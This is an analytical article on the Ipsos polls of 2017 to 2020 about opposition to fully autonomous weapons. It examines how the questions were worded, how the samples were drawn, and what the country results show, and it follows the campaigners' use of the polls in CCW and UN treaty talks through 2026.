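# The Ipsos polls on fully autonomous weapons, 2017 to 2020

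## How the three polls were made and what they asked

The market research company Ipsos ran three online surveys on fully autonomous weapons, in January 2017, late 2018 and late 2020. It asked adults in more than 20 countries how they felt about the wartime use of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. On average across the countries, more than half of respondents opposed this in every survey.

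| Poll | Countries | Respondents | Oppose | Support | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 11,500 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| November–December 2018 | 26 | 18,795 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 28 | 20,505 | 61% or 62% | 21% | 17% |

Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and campaigners usually call them "killer robots". An ordinary armed drone is not fully autonomous, because a human operator chooses its targets.

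The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign) is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty banning these weapons. Human Rights Watch co-founded it in 2012 and coordinated it when the polls came out. The coalition grew from 75 member organisations in August 2018, according to Human Rights Watch's report *Heed the Call*, to 172 by the time of the third poll, by Human Rights Watch's count. It has focused mainly on the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They held three informal meetings of experts and then, according to Human Rights Watch, agreed in 2016 to set up a formal expert group. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block the others. According to the Campaign's *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots*, Russia did this in November 2018, the month interviewing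 for the second poll began.

### Who paid

The Campaign paid for at least two of the three polls. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of…* (2019) and *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) both list Human Rights Watch and the Campaign as the company's clients.

It is less clear who commissioned the first poll. Ipsos named no client when it published the results in February 2017 in *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), summarising a talk by Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign in *Measurement in AI Policy*, reported that the Campaign commissioned this poll too. Kosmyna had worked in Human Rights Watch's arms division and was well placed to know. But the account is second-hand, and it gets at least one other detail wrong, giving the number of countries in the 2018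 poll as 28 instead of 26.

Other members of the coalition wrote about the 2017 poll as if the coalition had not commissioned it. Mines Action Canada co-founded the Campaign, and its *New poll indicates that 55% of Canadians oppose autonomous weapons systems* describes the poll as the first global survey that "included a question on autonomous weapons", which sounds like one item on Ipsos's regular monthly questionnaire. In January 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that the Campaign had commissioned the new poll, but said only that the same company had conducted the earlier one. It seems more likely that Ipsos asked the question on its own account in 2017 and that the Campaign took it up afterwards, though the sources conflict. If Ipsos acted alone in 2017, the question that the Campaign later paid for was mostly a pollster's work rather than an advocate's, which has some bearing on how far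 to trust the wording.

### The question

Respondents first read a short explanation that the United Nations was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of these weapons, and that the weapons differ from present-day drones because they select and attack targets without human intervention. Ipsos then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. They could support or oppose it, strongly or somewhat, or answer that they were unsure. The headline figures combine the "strongly" and "somewhat" answers. Mines Action Canada reported, for example, that Canada's 55% opposition in 2017 consisted of 34% strongly opposed and 21% somewhat opposed.

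Ipsos changed the wording between the first and second polls. The 2017 wording appears in Mines Action Canada's statement, and the later wording in Ipsos's own releases.

| Part of the text | 2017 | 2018 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What the UN is reviewing | "autonomous weapons systems" | "lethal autonomous weapons systems" |
| What they can do | "These systems are capable of" | "These weapons systems would be capable of" |
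| The question itself | "the use of autonomous weapons in war" | "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war" |

The rest of the text is the same apart from punctuation. Human Rights Watch described the change at the time as a slight revision. In 2021, however, Ipsos stated that respondents to all three surveys had seen the same text, and printed the 2018 version. This is wrong for 2017. Mines Action Canada quoted the earlier wording in the week the results appeared, and *Heed the Call*, which Human Rights Watch published before the second poll, also quotes the phrase without "lethal".

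The new version uses the loaded word "lethal" twice, which would probably raise opposition a little, though people who had just read about machines attacking targets in war could already infer that somebody might die. It also changes "are capable" to "would be capable", which makes an existing weapon a prospective one, and the effect of that on the answers is hard to guess. Ipsos did not test the two versions on comparable groups at the same time, so some unknown part of the rise from 56% to 61% may come from the wording. The comparison between 2018 and 2020 does not have this problem.

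The explanation probably affected the answers more than any of these edits. Many respondents were probably thinking about the subject for the first time and relied mostly on those few lines of text. They learned from them that the UN had found moral and legal issues worth reviewing, and the contrast with drones drew their attention to the absence of a human. The explanation gave no argument for the weapons, such as putting fewer soldiers at risk, and no explicit argument against them.

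People have since read several things into the answers that the question did not cover. Ipsos did not ask whether governments should ban the weapons or negotiate a treaty. It also did not ask about developing them, although Human Rights Watch announced the 2018 result as opposition to "the development of weapons systems" of this kind. Its announcement of the 2020 poll correctly refers to using them. Ipsos asked about development as well as use only in a later poll for the organisation Lex International, reported in *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The three earlier polls also did not distinguish attack from defence, such as defence against incoming missiles, or ask what respondents would want if an enemy already had such weapons. Someone who disliked the idea of these weapons in war but would accept them in one of those cases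 could only choose "somewhat oppose" or an answer near it.

In 2018 and 2020, Ipsos asked opponents a second question, about their reasons. They could choose more than one concern from a list: that the weapons would be illegal, unaccountable, too expensive or prone to technical failure, or that they would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. In both polls, 66% of opponents chose the moral concern. Opponents were 61% of everyone interviewed, so this was about 40% of the total. Ipsos gave supporters no matching list, so the polls don't show why people favoured the weapons.

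### The samples

Ipsos ran all three polls on Global Advisor, its recurring multi-country survey, which draws on panels of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires online. It aimed for about 1,000 people in the larger countries and about 500 in the others. It weighted the 2018 and 2020 answers so that the samples matched census data. For example, if young men made up a smaller share of a sample than of the country's population, each young man's answer counted for more than one.

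The sample sizes Ipsos reported for 2017 are inconsistent. Ipsos gave a total of 11,500 respondents, but also samples of roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, Great Britain, India, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, which alone would make about 12,000. If Ipsos instead surveyed 500 people in each of 23 countries, the total would be exactly 11,500, and the 2017 figures for those twelve countries would be less precise than Ipsos indicated.

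Weighting cannot add people who are not online to the sample. Ipsos considered its 2018 samples representative in 16 countries, within the ages covered. In the other ten (Brazil, China, Colombia, India, Israel, Mexico, Peru, Russia, South Africa and Turkey), it warned that respondents came from a more affluent and connected part of the population. In 2020 it described such samples as more urban, more educated or richer than the country as a whole. The Indian figures therefore apply to Indians who have internet access and are inclined to join a survey panel.

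The first two polls also had an upper age limit of 64, which the third raised to 74. This affects the comparison because opposition rises with age. In 2020 Ipsos found 54% opposed among people under 35 and 69% among those aged 50 to 74. If people aged 65 to 74 made up a tenth of the 2020 sample and 70% of them opposed the weapons, leaving them out would lower the overall figure by about one point. Since that figure barely changed between 2018 and 2020, a like-for-like comparison might show a slight fall.

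Ipsos calculated the overall result as a country average, in which each country counts equally. Hungary therefore counts as much as India, which has well over a hundred times as many people. The simple mean of the published 2018 country figures is 60.96%, which matches the reported 61%. That figure is the average level of opposition across the surveyed countries, not the share of their combined population, or of humanity, that opposes the weapons.

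### How precise the figures are

A margin of error relies on random selection. If everyone in a population has a known chance of being picked, statisticians can work out how far a sample is likely to differ from the population by luck. People who volunteer for a panel have no known chance of being picked, so Ipsos reports a credibility interval instead. This is a range in which the true value probably lies, calculated with a Bayesian model that combines the answers with prior assumptions. The interval is ±3.5 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 and ±5 for a sample of 500.

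The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body in the United States, urged caution about this measure in *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) and stressed that it is not the margin of error the public knows. In *Our Brave New World*, Ipsos called AAPOR's statement fair and defended the Bayesian approach as one possible way to handle non-random samples. The committee of the European Survey Research Association, in *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (2026), complained that newspapers and broadcasters give more and more space to online polls of this type without enough scrutiny of their methods.

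Weighting makes some answers count more than others, which widens the uncertainty further. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) notes that the effect can be substantial. Statisticians express it as a design effect, which Ipsos put at 1.5 for the 2018 poll. A sample of 1,000 then carries about as much information as 667 unweighted interviews. Multiplying the intervals by the square root of 1.5 would give roughly ±4.3 for 1,000 people and ±6.1 for 500. Ipsos published somewhat wider intervals of ±5.0 and ±6.5.

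These adjusted intervals are the better guide to single countries. A change between two polls carries the uncertainty of both, so its interval is about ±9 points for two samples of 500 and about ±7 for two samples of 1,000. The average over 26 countries is much more precise because chance errors in different countries tend to cancel out. Its interval is a little over ±1 point if the national samples are treated as independent, but that covers only chance error. If people who join online panels differ from the rest of their country in their views on military robots, and differ in the same direction everywhere, averaging will not remove that bias.

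### 61% or 62% in 2020

Ipsos put average opposition in the third poll at 61%, but its client announced 62% in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*. The difference is too small to affect any argument about the weapons, but readers will come across both figures, and the published data suggest where the 62% came from.

The Campaign published opposition figures for all 28 countries. Their average is 61.4%, which rounds to the 61% that Ipsos reported. Counting every respondent equally, instead of every country, would give about 60.9%, so that doesn't explain the 62% either. The 62% may be the average for the 26 countries that Ipsos polled first, between 20 November and 4 December 2020. Ipsos polled Israel (53%) and Colombia (66%) between 23 December and 8 January, and without them the average is 61.54%, which rounds to 62%.

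So the Campaign may have taken its headline from the first batch of results and kept it when the last two countries' results arrived. That would also explain why the Campaign wrote of "nearly 19,000 people", since the intended samples for those 26 countries total 19,000, whereas Ipsos reported 20,505 for the full poll. Slightly different data could also explain why women's support for the weapons was 17% in Ipsos's release and 16% in the Campaign's. This evidence is not conclusive, because the national figures are rounded, which could shift either average by about a tenth of a point, and "nearly 19,000" would equally well describe the 18,795 respondents of 2018.

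The country lists differ too. Ipsos listed a Saudi sample but not a Colombian one, although it had mentioned 500 Colombian interviews a few lines earlier. The Campaign listed Colombia but not Saudi Arabia. Ipsos may well have interviewed people in both countries. The 28 countries on the Campaign's list should have produced about 20,000 interviews, and a Saudi sample of 500 would bring the total almost exactly to the 20,505 that Ipsos reported. Ipsos (2020) had Saudi respondents for a separate 27-country survey with the same fieldwork dates. Ipsos also listed Saudi Arabia for the 2017 poll, but it is not among the 23 countries that Human Rights Watch later counted for that poll. Ipsos did not explain the Saudi listing in either release.

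## Results by country and how they changed

In the third poll, opposition to fully autonomous weapons ranged from 36% in India to 76% in Sweden. More than half of respondents opposed the weapons in all 28 countries except India and France. The table gives the percentage opposed in each poll, with countries ordered by their 2020 result. A dash means the poll did not include that country.

| Country | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | Change 2018–2020 |
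|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 62 | 71 | 76 | +5 |
| Turkey | 57 | 78 | 73 | −5 |
| Hungary | 61 | 74 | 70 | −4 |
| Germany | 65 | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| Norway | – | – | 67 | – |
| Belgium | 57–62 | 63 | 66 | +3 |
| Colombia | – | 73 | 66 | −7 |
| Mexico | 65–66 | 64 | 66 | +2 |
| South Africa | 62–64 | 59 | 66 | +7 |
| Spain | 66 | 65 | 66 | +1 |
| Peru | 67 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Poland | 49 | 62 | 65 | +3 |
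| South Korea | 62 | 74 | 65 | −9 |
| Australia | 53–58 | 59 | 64 | +5 |
| Brazil | 52 | 46 | 62 | +16 |
| Canada | 55 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Switzerland | – | – | 60 | – |
| Argentina | 66 | 64 | 59 | −5 |
| Italy | 52–57 | 58 | 59 | +1 |
| Japan | 51–53 | 48 | 59 | +11 |
| Netherlands | – | 68 | 59 | −9 |
| Russia | 69 | 59 | 58 | −1 |
| Great Britain | 55–56 | 54 | 56 | +2 |
| United States | 45 | 52 | 55 | +3 |
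| China | 36 | 60 | 53 | −7 |
| Israel | – | 41 | 53 | +12 |
| France | 46 | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| India | 31 | 37 | 36 | −1 |
| Average of the 23 countries in all three polls | 56.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 | +0.5 |

The 2018 figures come from Ipsos and the 2020 figures from the Campaign. Many of the 2017 figures are derived from the changes Human Rights Watch reported in 2019. It described the changes in seven countries only loosely, for instance as a fall of one or two points, so the 2017 column gives a likely range for those countries.

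Opposition was highest in Russia in 2017, Turkey in 2018 and Sweden in 2020. It was lowest in India in all three polls, and India is the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents every time. Indian support was 60% in 2017, 50% in 2018 and 56% in 2020. Ipsos wrote in 2021 that India had also shown majority support in 2018, though 50% is not quite a majority. The changes in Indian opposition are small enough to be due to chance.

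Chinese respondents also leaned in favour of the weapons in 2017, by 47% to 36%. Less than two years later they opposed them by 60% to 32%. Opposition rose by 24 points, while support fell by 15 and the unsure share fell by 9, from about 17% to 8%. In the United States, support fell from 34% to 24% between the first two polls, but opposition rose only from 45% to 52% because more people were unsure. Opposition then edged up to 55%.

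### From 2017 to 2018

Ipsos's headline average for opposition rose from 56% to 61% between the first two polls, but the second poll covered three more countries. In the 23 countries included in all three polls, average opposition rose from 56.3% to 61.0%. The three added countries made little difference to the headline average because low opposition in Israel offset high opposition in Colombia and the Netherlands.

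The 4.7-point rise is too large to be explained by sampling error. If the national samples are independent, the interval around a change in the 23-country average is a little under ±2 points. But the rise varied widely by country. Human Rights Watch counted 14 countries where opposition rose and nine where it fell. China (+24) and Turkey (+21) accounted for about two-fifths of the net increase, and without them the average rises by only about 3 points.

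That calculation is somewhat biased, since it removes the two largest rises but keeps the largest falls. Removing Russia (−10) and Brazil (−6) as well brings the rise back to about 4 points. The two largest rises therefore inflated the overall increase but did not account for all of it.

The question's new wording could explain much of an average rise in opposition of 3 or 4 points, since harsher wording would probably push answers in the same direction in most countries. It does not explain well why opposition rose by 24 points in China but fell by 10 in Russia, unless the translated questions changed in very different ways.

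Human Rights Watch and the Campaign both wrote that majorities in 20 countries opposed the weapons in 2018. The correct number is 22, since Ipsos polled 26 countries and both organisations list only India, Israel, Brazil and Japan as exceptions. The mistake may have arisen because 20 is the correct count for the 23 countries that Ipsos had also polled in 2017.

### From 2018 to 2020

The average barely moved between the second and third polls, but many national figures did. Of the 26 countries in both polls, the figure rose in 13, fell in 11 and stayed the same in two. The typical change was about 5 points in either direction. The largest rises were in Brazil (+16), Israel (+12) and Japan (+11), and the largest falls were in France (−12), South Korea (−9) and the Netherlands (−9). China and Colombia each fell by 7.

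In its announcement, the Campaign reported that opposition had increased in 13 of the 26 countries and named the six largest increases, but did not mention that opposition had fallen in 11. Human Rights Watch's longer country analysis also left out the falls. The Campaign had, however, reported the falls in Russia and Brazil when it announced the 2018 results. In 2021 it said that public sentiment had "not diminished", which was true of the average but not of France, where opposition had fallen.

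Many of these changes could be chance. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* warns that the margin for a change between two polls may be larger than readers expect. South Korea is a useful example. Ipsos interviewed about 500 people there each time, and the interval for a sample of that size, adjusted for weighting, was ±6.5 points in 2018. If the same interval applies to 2020, the interval for the change is

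√(6.5² + 6.5²) ≈ 9.2 points.

The measured fall was 9 points, from 74% to 65%, but the true change could be anything from roughly zero to a fall of 18 points. For France, where each poll had about 1,000 people and a margin of error of ±5.0 points, the same calculation gives a margin of about ±7 points for the change. The measured fall there was 12 points, well over that margin, so French opposition probably did decline.

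By this test, only four of the 26 changes are clearly larger than chance would readily produce: the rises in Brazil, Israel and Japan, and the fall in France. The falls in the Netherlands, China and South Korea are borderline. With 26 comparisons and a 95% interval, one or two countries would probably exceed the limit by chance, so four suggests some real movement, or differences between the panels Ipsos used in the two years.

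The direction of the changes also looks partly like regression to the mean. In 2018, opposition was above 70% in six countries, and by the next poll it had fallen in all but Sweden. Among the six countries with the lowest opposition in 2018, it rose in all but India. An unusually high result is often partly due to chance in who was sampled, and the next sample is unlikely to lean as far in the same direction. Views could also have become more alike across countries, but two polls are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

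Opposition in France rose from 46% to 59%, then fell to 47%. Comparing only two polls can therefore be misleading, since the first two suggest that the public was turning sharply against the weapons and the last two suggest the reverse. In Brazil, opposition fell from 52% to 46%, then rose to 62%.

Pew Research Center recommends looking for a pattern across several polls. By that standard, the better evidence of rising opposition comes from the countries where it rose from each poll to the next, which were Sweden, Poland, the United States, Italy, Australia and Belgium. Over the whole period, opposition rose 14 points in Sweden, 16 in Poland and 10 in the United States. Chance would not readily explain increases this large, but the change of wording affects these comparisons too. Opposition fell both times in Russia and Argentina. Russia's total fall of 11 points is also larger than the interval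 for two samples of 500, but nearly all of it came between the first two polls.

### People who were unsure

On average, 17% of respondents were unsure in both 2018 and 2020, but the share varied widely between countries. In 2018 it was about 7% in Colombia and 38% in Japan. The percentage opposed is therefore a rather poor measure of how divided a country is.

Human Rights Watch grouped Japan with India, Israel and Brazil in 2018 because fewer than half of respondents in each country opposed the weapons. But only 14% of Japanese respondents supported them. Among those who gave an opinion, 77% were opposed in Japan and 65% in China, although China's published opposition figure, which counts all respondents, was 12 points higher than Japan's. In Israel, 41% supported the weapons and 41% opposed them.

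Shifts in the unsure share help explain some of the later changes. In Japan it had fallen to 29% by 2020, which accounts for most of the 11-point rise in opposition. Few supporters seem to have moved to opposition, since there were few to begin with. In the Netherlands the unsure share rose from about 20% to 26%, so most of the fall in opposition there reflects more uncertainty rather than more support.

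In France, opposition fell by 12 points. Support rose by about 7 points, from 16% to about 23%, and the unsure share rose by about 5 points, from about 25% to 30%, the highest of any country in 2020.

Human Rights Watch's *killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 75% of people with a firm opinion opposed the weapons. The arithmetic is right, but the figure excludes people who were unsure. It would describe the whole public only if the unsure eventually divided in the same way as everyone else, and there is no particular reason to expect that of people who may never have thought about the subject.

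### Sex and age

Women and men opposed the weapons at similar rates. In 2020, 63% of women and 60% of men were opposed, compared with 62% and 60% in 2018. They differed more in support, with 17% of women and 26% of men in favor in 2020, while 20% of women and 14% of men were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion that year, about 79% of women and 70% of men were opposed.

Men were already more likely than women to support the weapons in the first Ipsos poll, by 29% to 20%. The gap was much wider in the United States, where 45% of men and 23% of women supported them.

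Age made more difference to opposition than sex did, with a gap of 15 points in 2020 between people under 35 and those aged 50 to 74. Human Rights Watch reported 68% opposition among people aged 50 to 64, the same as in 2018. Opposition in this group therefore did not change between the two polls, unless Human Rights Watch reused the 2018 figure.

Younger people were also more favourable in 2017, when 29% of under-35s supported the weapons, compared with 18% of people aged 50 to 64. Three polls in four years cannot show whether people turn against the weapons as they get older or whether today's younger generation will keep its more favourable view. The second possibility would matter more to anyone relying on public opposition to last.

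### Opponents' reasons

The table shows how many opponents chose each of the main concerns on Ipsos's list. They could choose more than one. The right-hand column gives the 2020 answers as rough shares of everyone interviewed.

| Concern | Opponents, 2018 | Opponents, 2020 | All respondents, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines should not be allowed to kill | 66% | 66% | 40% |
| The weapons would be unaccountable | 54% or 48% | 53% | 32% |
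| They would be subject to technical failures | 45% | 42% | 26% |
| They would be illegal | 21% | 24% | 15% |

The moral concern came first in both years by a clear margin. The 40% in the last column is best read as a minimum, since some people who supported the weapons or were unsure may have shared the moral objection. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reported a broadly similar result from a later survey, in which fully autonomous lethal force was the least supported of six military uses of AI in each of nine countries.

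Ipsos split the countries between two tables in 2018 and printed a different total for the accountability concern in each, 54% in the first and 48% in the second, though both totals were meant to cover all 26 countries. The national figures average about 55%, or 53% if each opponent counts equally, so 54% is almost certainly the correct total. Using 48% would make a stable result look like a 5-point rise by 2020.

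The order of concerns also varied between countries. In 2018, 85% of French opponents chose the moral concern, compared with 50% in Israel, where 77% chose accountability. Accountability also led the moral concern by 15 points or more in Argentina, Mexico and Colombia. Peruvian opponents were most worried about technical failure (72%). Only a minority of opponents in each country chose illegality, but the share was 40% in France and 12% in South Korea.

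These national figures are based on fewer people than the main results because they include only people who opposed the weapons. Only 205 Israelis answered the question about reasons, for example. Ipsos' *Credibility Intervals for Online Polling* gives an interval of ±7.9 points for a sample of 200 and ±6.0 for one of 350. The gap between accountability and morality in Israel is far too wide to be due to chance. In Turkey, accountability led by 56% to 54%, which is too small a difference to show which reason was more common.

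Only 19% of the 525 opponents in the United States were concerned about technical failure, compared with 59% in Canada, 60% in Great Britain and 65% in Australia. Americans may be that much more confident in military machinery, but these tables contain an error elsewhere, so a misplaced number seems at least as likely.

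## The campaigners' case: public opposition as a reason for a treaty

Campaigners cited these figures to argue that governments should negotiate a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. The main advocate was Mary Wareham, who directed arms advocacy at Human Rights Watch and coordinated the Campaign when the two later polls came out. Amnesty International, a member of the coalition, made much the same case in its UK branch's *Killer robots*.

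### The argument

Campaigners argue that about three in five people oppose the weapons and that this opposition has lasted. Its persistence matters because a government can dismiss a brief reaction to the news more easily than a repeated result. In January 2019 Wareham described public sentiment as "hardening". Two years later, when the average had barely moved, she stressed that opposition had not weakened.

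The third step in the campaigners' case is that opponents' most common concern was that machines should not be allowed to kill. Engineers could address a fear of malfunctions by making the weapons more reliable, but that would not remove this objection.

Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States indicated at the CCW meeting of November 2018 that they would not support negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Ipsos found majorities against the weapons in all these countries except Israel, where opinion was evenly split. Rasha Abdul Rahim of Amnesty concluded that the states blocking a ban were "totally out of step with public opinion" and should start negotiating. Her conclusion doesn't fit India, which Human Rights Watch later counted among the states blocking a treaty, because supporters of the weapons outnumbered opponents there in every poll.

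Government positions had little to do with the poll results. In August 2020 Human Rights Watch listed 30 countries that wanted a ban, and the third Ipsos poll, a few months later, covered six of them: Argentina, Brazil, China, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Opposition averaged 62% in those six countries and 61% in the other 22 countries polled. That supports Amnesty's complaint that governments were not following public opinion. But it also suggests that strong public opposition puts little pressure on governments, perhaps because few people vote on this issue. Ipsos did not ask how much respondents cared about it.

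### The Martens Clause

Human Rights Watch also made a legal version of the argument in *Heed the Call* in August 2018. It relies on the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war named after the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the great powers and the smaller states disagreed about how much authority an occupying army should have over the local population. As a compromise, Martens proposed that in cases the treaty did not cover, international law would still protect people, including through principles that follow from humanity and the public conscience. Versions of the clause now appear in the Geneva Conventions and several disarmament treaties.

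Human Rights Watch argues that the Martens Clause applies to fully autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them, and that states must therefore consider whether the weapons offend the public conscience. It defines this conscience as moral guidelines based on a knowledge of right and wrong, and treats the opinions of the public and of governments as evidence of it. It cites several surveys in which majorities opposed the weapons, the 26 states that supported a ban by July 2018, and the near-unanimous insistence on human control at the CCW meeting that April. It concludes that states should ban the weapons before anyone fields them.

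Campaigners made this argument before the polls were conducted. Human Rights Watch (2015) invoked the clause based on one campaigner's experience that most audiences reacted to the weapons with visceral dislike. The surveys later provided better evidence for that claim.

One reply is that a poll majority is not a legal standard. The Martens Clause doesn't specify what percentage would be enough, whose public counts or how much people need to know about the subject. In France, opposition fell from 59% in 2018 to 47% two years later. If the first figure expressed the public conscience, it is unclear whether the second did. People can also oppose a weapon for reasons unrelated to conscience, such as its cost. Only about 40% of all respondents in 2020 are known to have raised the moral objection.

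Human Rights Watch concedes that experts disagree about whether the clause restates customary law, creates law of its own or only guides the interpretation of other rules. It argues that the clause at least gives states a moral standard for judging new weapons. Human Rights Watch also gives more weight to open letters and statements by experts than to surveys, because experts have thought about the subject in more depth. Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher there, took this approach when she addressed the CCW's expert group in August 2018. *Banning ‘Killer Robots’* (Docherty, 2018), the published version of her address, cites statements by states, AI researchers, faith leaders and Nobel Peace Prize laureates. It mentions the general public but gives no poll figure.

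This answer makes the legal argument rely less on the polls, so a bad poll would weaken it less. The other evidence has a weakness too, because people who sign open letters are not a cross-section of experts. *Heed the Call* also urges governments to speak out against the weapons to develop the public conscience further, so some of the evidence for that conscience would come from the campaign itself.

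However, the campaigners want a new treaty, and states can adopt one on moral grounds whatever the Martens Clause requires, so the campaigners don't need to win the legal dispute. *Heed the Call* cites the ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent. CCW states adopted that ban in 1995, before the weapons came into use.

### From opposing use to wanting a ban

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, but Ipsos asked only about use in war. The Campaign, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty all overlooked this difference when they announced the 2018 result. Governments treat development and use differently. Human Rights Watch's 2020 list, for example, recorded China as seeking a ban on use only. A respondent could easily hold the same view, for example because they wanted their own country to understand the technology in case an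 enemy used it.

People can oppose the weapons without wanting a treaty. Amnesty reported in 2019 that the British government said it had no intention of developing or using fully autonomous weapons, but opposed a ban because it might obstruct legitimate technology. Japan took a similar position in 2024. It did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, but it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Some people may likewise dislike the weapons but doubt that rival countries would obey a treaty.

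In October 2019 the Campaign commissioned a YouGov poll that asked people in ten European countries whether their country "should work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Human Rights Watch reported that, on average, 73% answered yes, 13% answered no, and 14% were unsure or preferred not to say. The table compares support for a ban in this poll with the share opposed to the weapons in the Ipsos polls before and after it.

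| Country | For a ban, YouGov 2019 | Opposed to use, Ipsos 2018 | Opposed to use, Ipsos 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 81% | – | – |
| Netherlands | 80% | 68% | 59% |
| Hungary | 78% | 74% | 70% |
| Spain | 77% | 65% | 66% |
| Italy | 75% | 58% | 59% |
| Norway | 72% | – | 67% |
| Switzerland | 72% | – | 60% |
| Belgium | 71% | 63% | 66% |
| Germany | 69% | 72% | 68% |
| Finland | 60% | – | – |

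In the six countries with all three figures, support for a ban averaged 75%, while opposition to the weapons, when people were asked how they felt about them, averaged 67% in 2018 and 65% in 2020. Part of the gap may come from the form of the question, since people tend to agree with proposals, and the two companies also used different samples. But if many opponents of the weapons had rejected a ban, support for a ban should have been lower than opposition to the weapons, not higher.

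For these countries, then, it seems reasonable to infer that people who oppose the weapons want a ban. The inference is less certain elsewhere. All ten governments were obvious targets for lobbying because they favoured keeping human control over the use of force but were not working for a new treaty. None was among the military powers leading the resistance to a treaty. The question also did not specify whether those powers would join a ban or comply with it, and it did not distinguish between developing the weapons and using them.

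### How campaigners used the polls

The Campaign and Human Rights Watch tied each set of results to the state of the CCW talks. When they published the second Ipsos poll in January 2019, CCW states had just agreed to keep talking without a clear goal or timetable. By Human Rights Watch's account, most states at the November meeting had wanted to negotiate a treaty, but Russia blocked this and had the next year's talks shortened. Human Rights Watch contrasted this outcome with the public's view and called for negotiations in another forum, pointing out that supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions had gone outside the CCW to agree treaties.

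The YouGov results appeared shortly before the CCW's annual meeting in November 2019, and Wareham called for a new forum by 2021. When the third Ipsos poll came out in February 2021, the talks had been stalled since the previous November because CCW members had not agreed on a programme of work for the year. Human Rights Watch again presented the figures as a reason to start negotiating.

It is hard to find clear cases of governments citing the Ipsos polls at the CCW or elsewhere in the UN, or of anyone citing them in national parliaments. Most documented uses are the campaigners' own announcements and press coverage of them. Lobbyists may well have quoted the figures to officials in private, but that would leave little public record.

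The polls also had no obvious effect on how many states wanted a ban. Human Rights Watch counted 28 in January 2019 and 30 that November, and the total was still 30 in August 2020. The two additions were Jordan and Namibia, and Ipsos had not polled either country.

### Negotiations since 2023

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. A second passed in December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, and set up informal consultations in New York for 2025. The General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block a resolution. But according to Human Rights Watch (2024), the second resolution did not start treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed negotiations.

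These votes came three years or more after the last of the polls, and there is little reason to think the polls caused them. Human Rights Watch had already counted more than 100 states in favour of a legally binding instrument in July 2018, before the second poll. The passages it quotes from the 2024 resolution concern arms races, escalation and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. Nor did countries always vote in line with public opinion. Turkey and Poland abstained in 2024, although Ipsos had found clear majorities against the weapons in both countries. Three countries voted against the 2024 resolution. The United States was not one of them, but in October 2026 it voted against a draft calling on CCW members to move to negotiations. That draft passed the Assembly's disarmament committee by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus also voted against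 it, and China abstained.

Meanwhile the CCW's expert group had been working since 2024 on "elements" of a possible instrument. By September 2026 Automated Decision Research, the Campaign's research arm, had counted more than 70 states that considered this work a suitable basis for negotiations (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group adopted the elements by consensus early that month. They call for responsible human command and for limits on the targets, duration and area of an attack, and they rule out transferring responsibility to a machine. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, noted that the group had not agreed on specific prohibitions. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict.

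The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026, then had to decide on the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a binding protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could update such a document more easily, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Halfway through the conference, the Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

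The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. It instructed the expert group to draft an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result will be binding. The previous mandate only required the group to formulate elements. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

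Accounts differ on who prevented a stronger result. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while the account Ziegler quotes names the United States among the opponents. Activists blamed both countries. The final document does not identify the objectors, according to 日本時事新聞.

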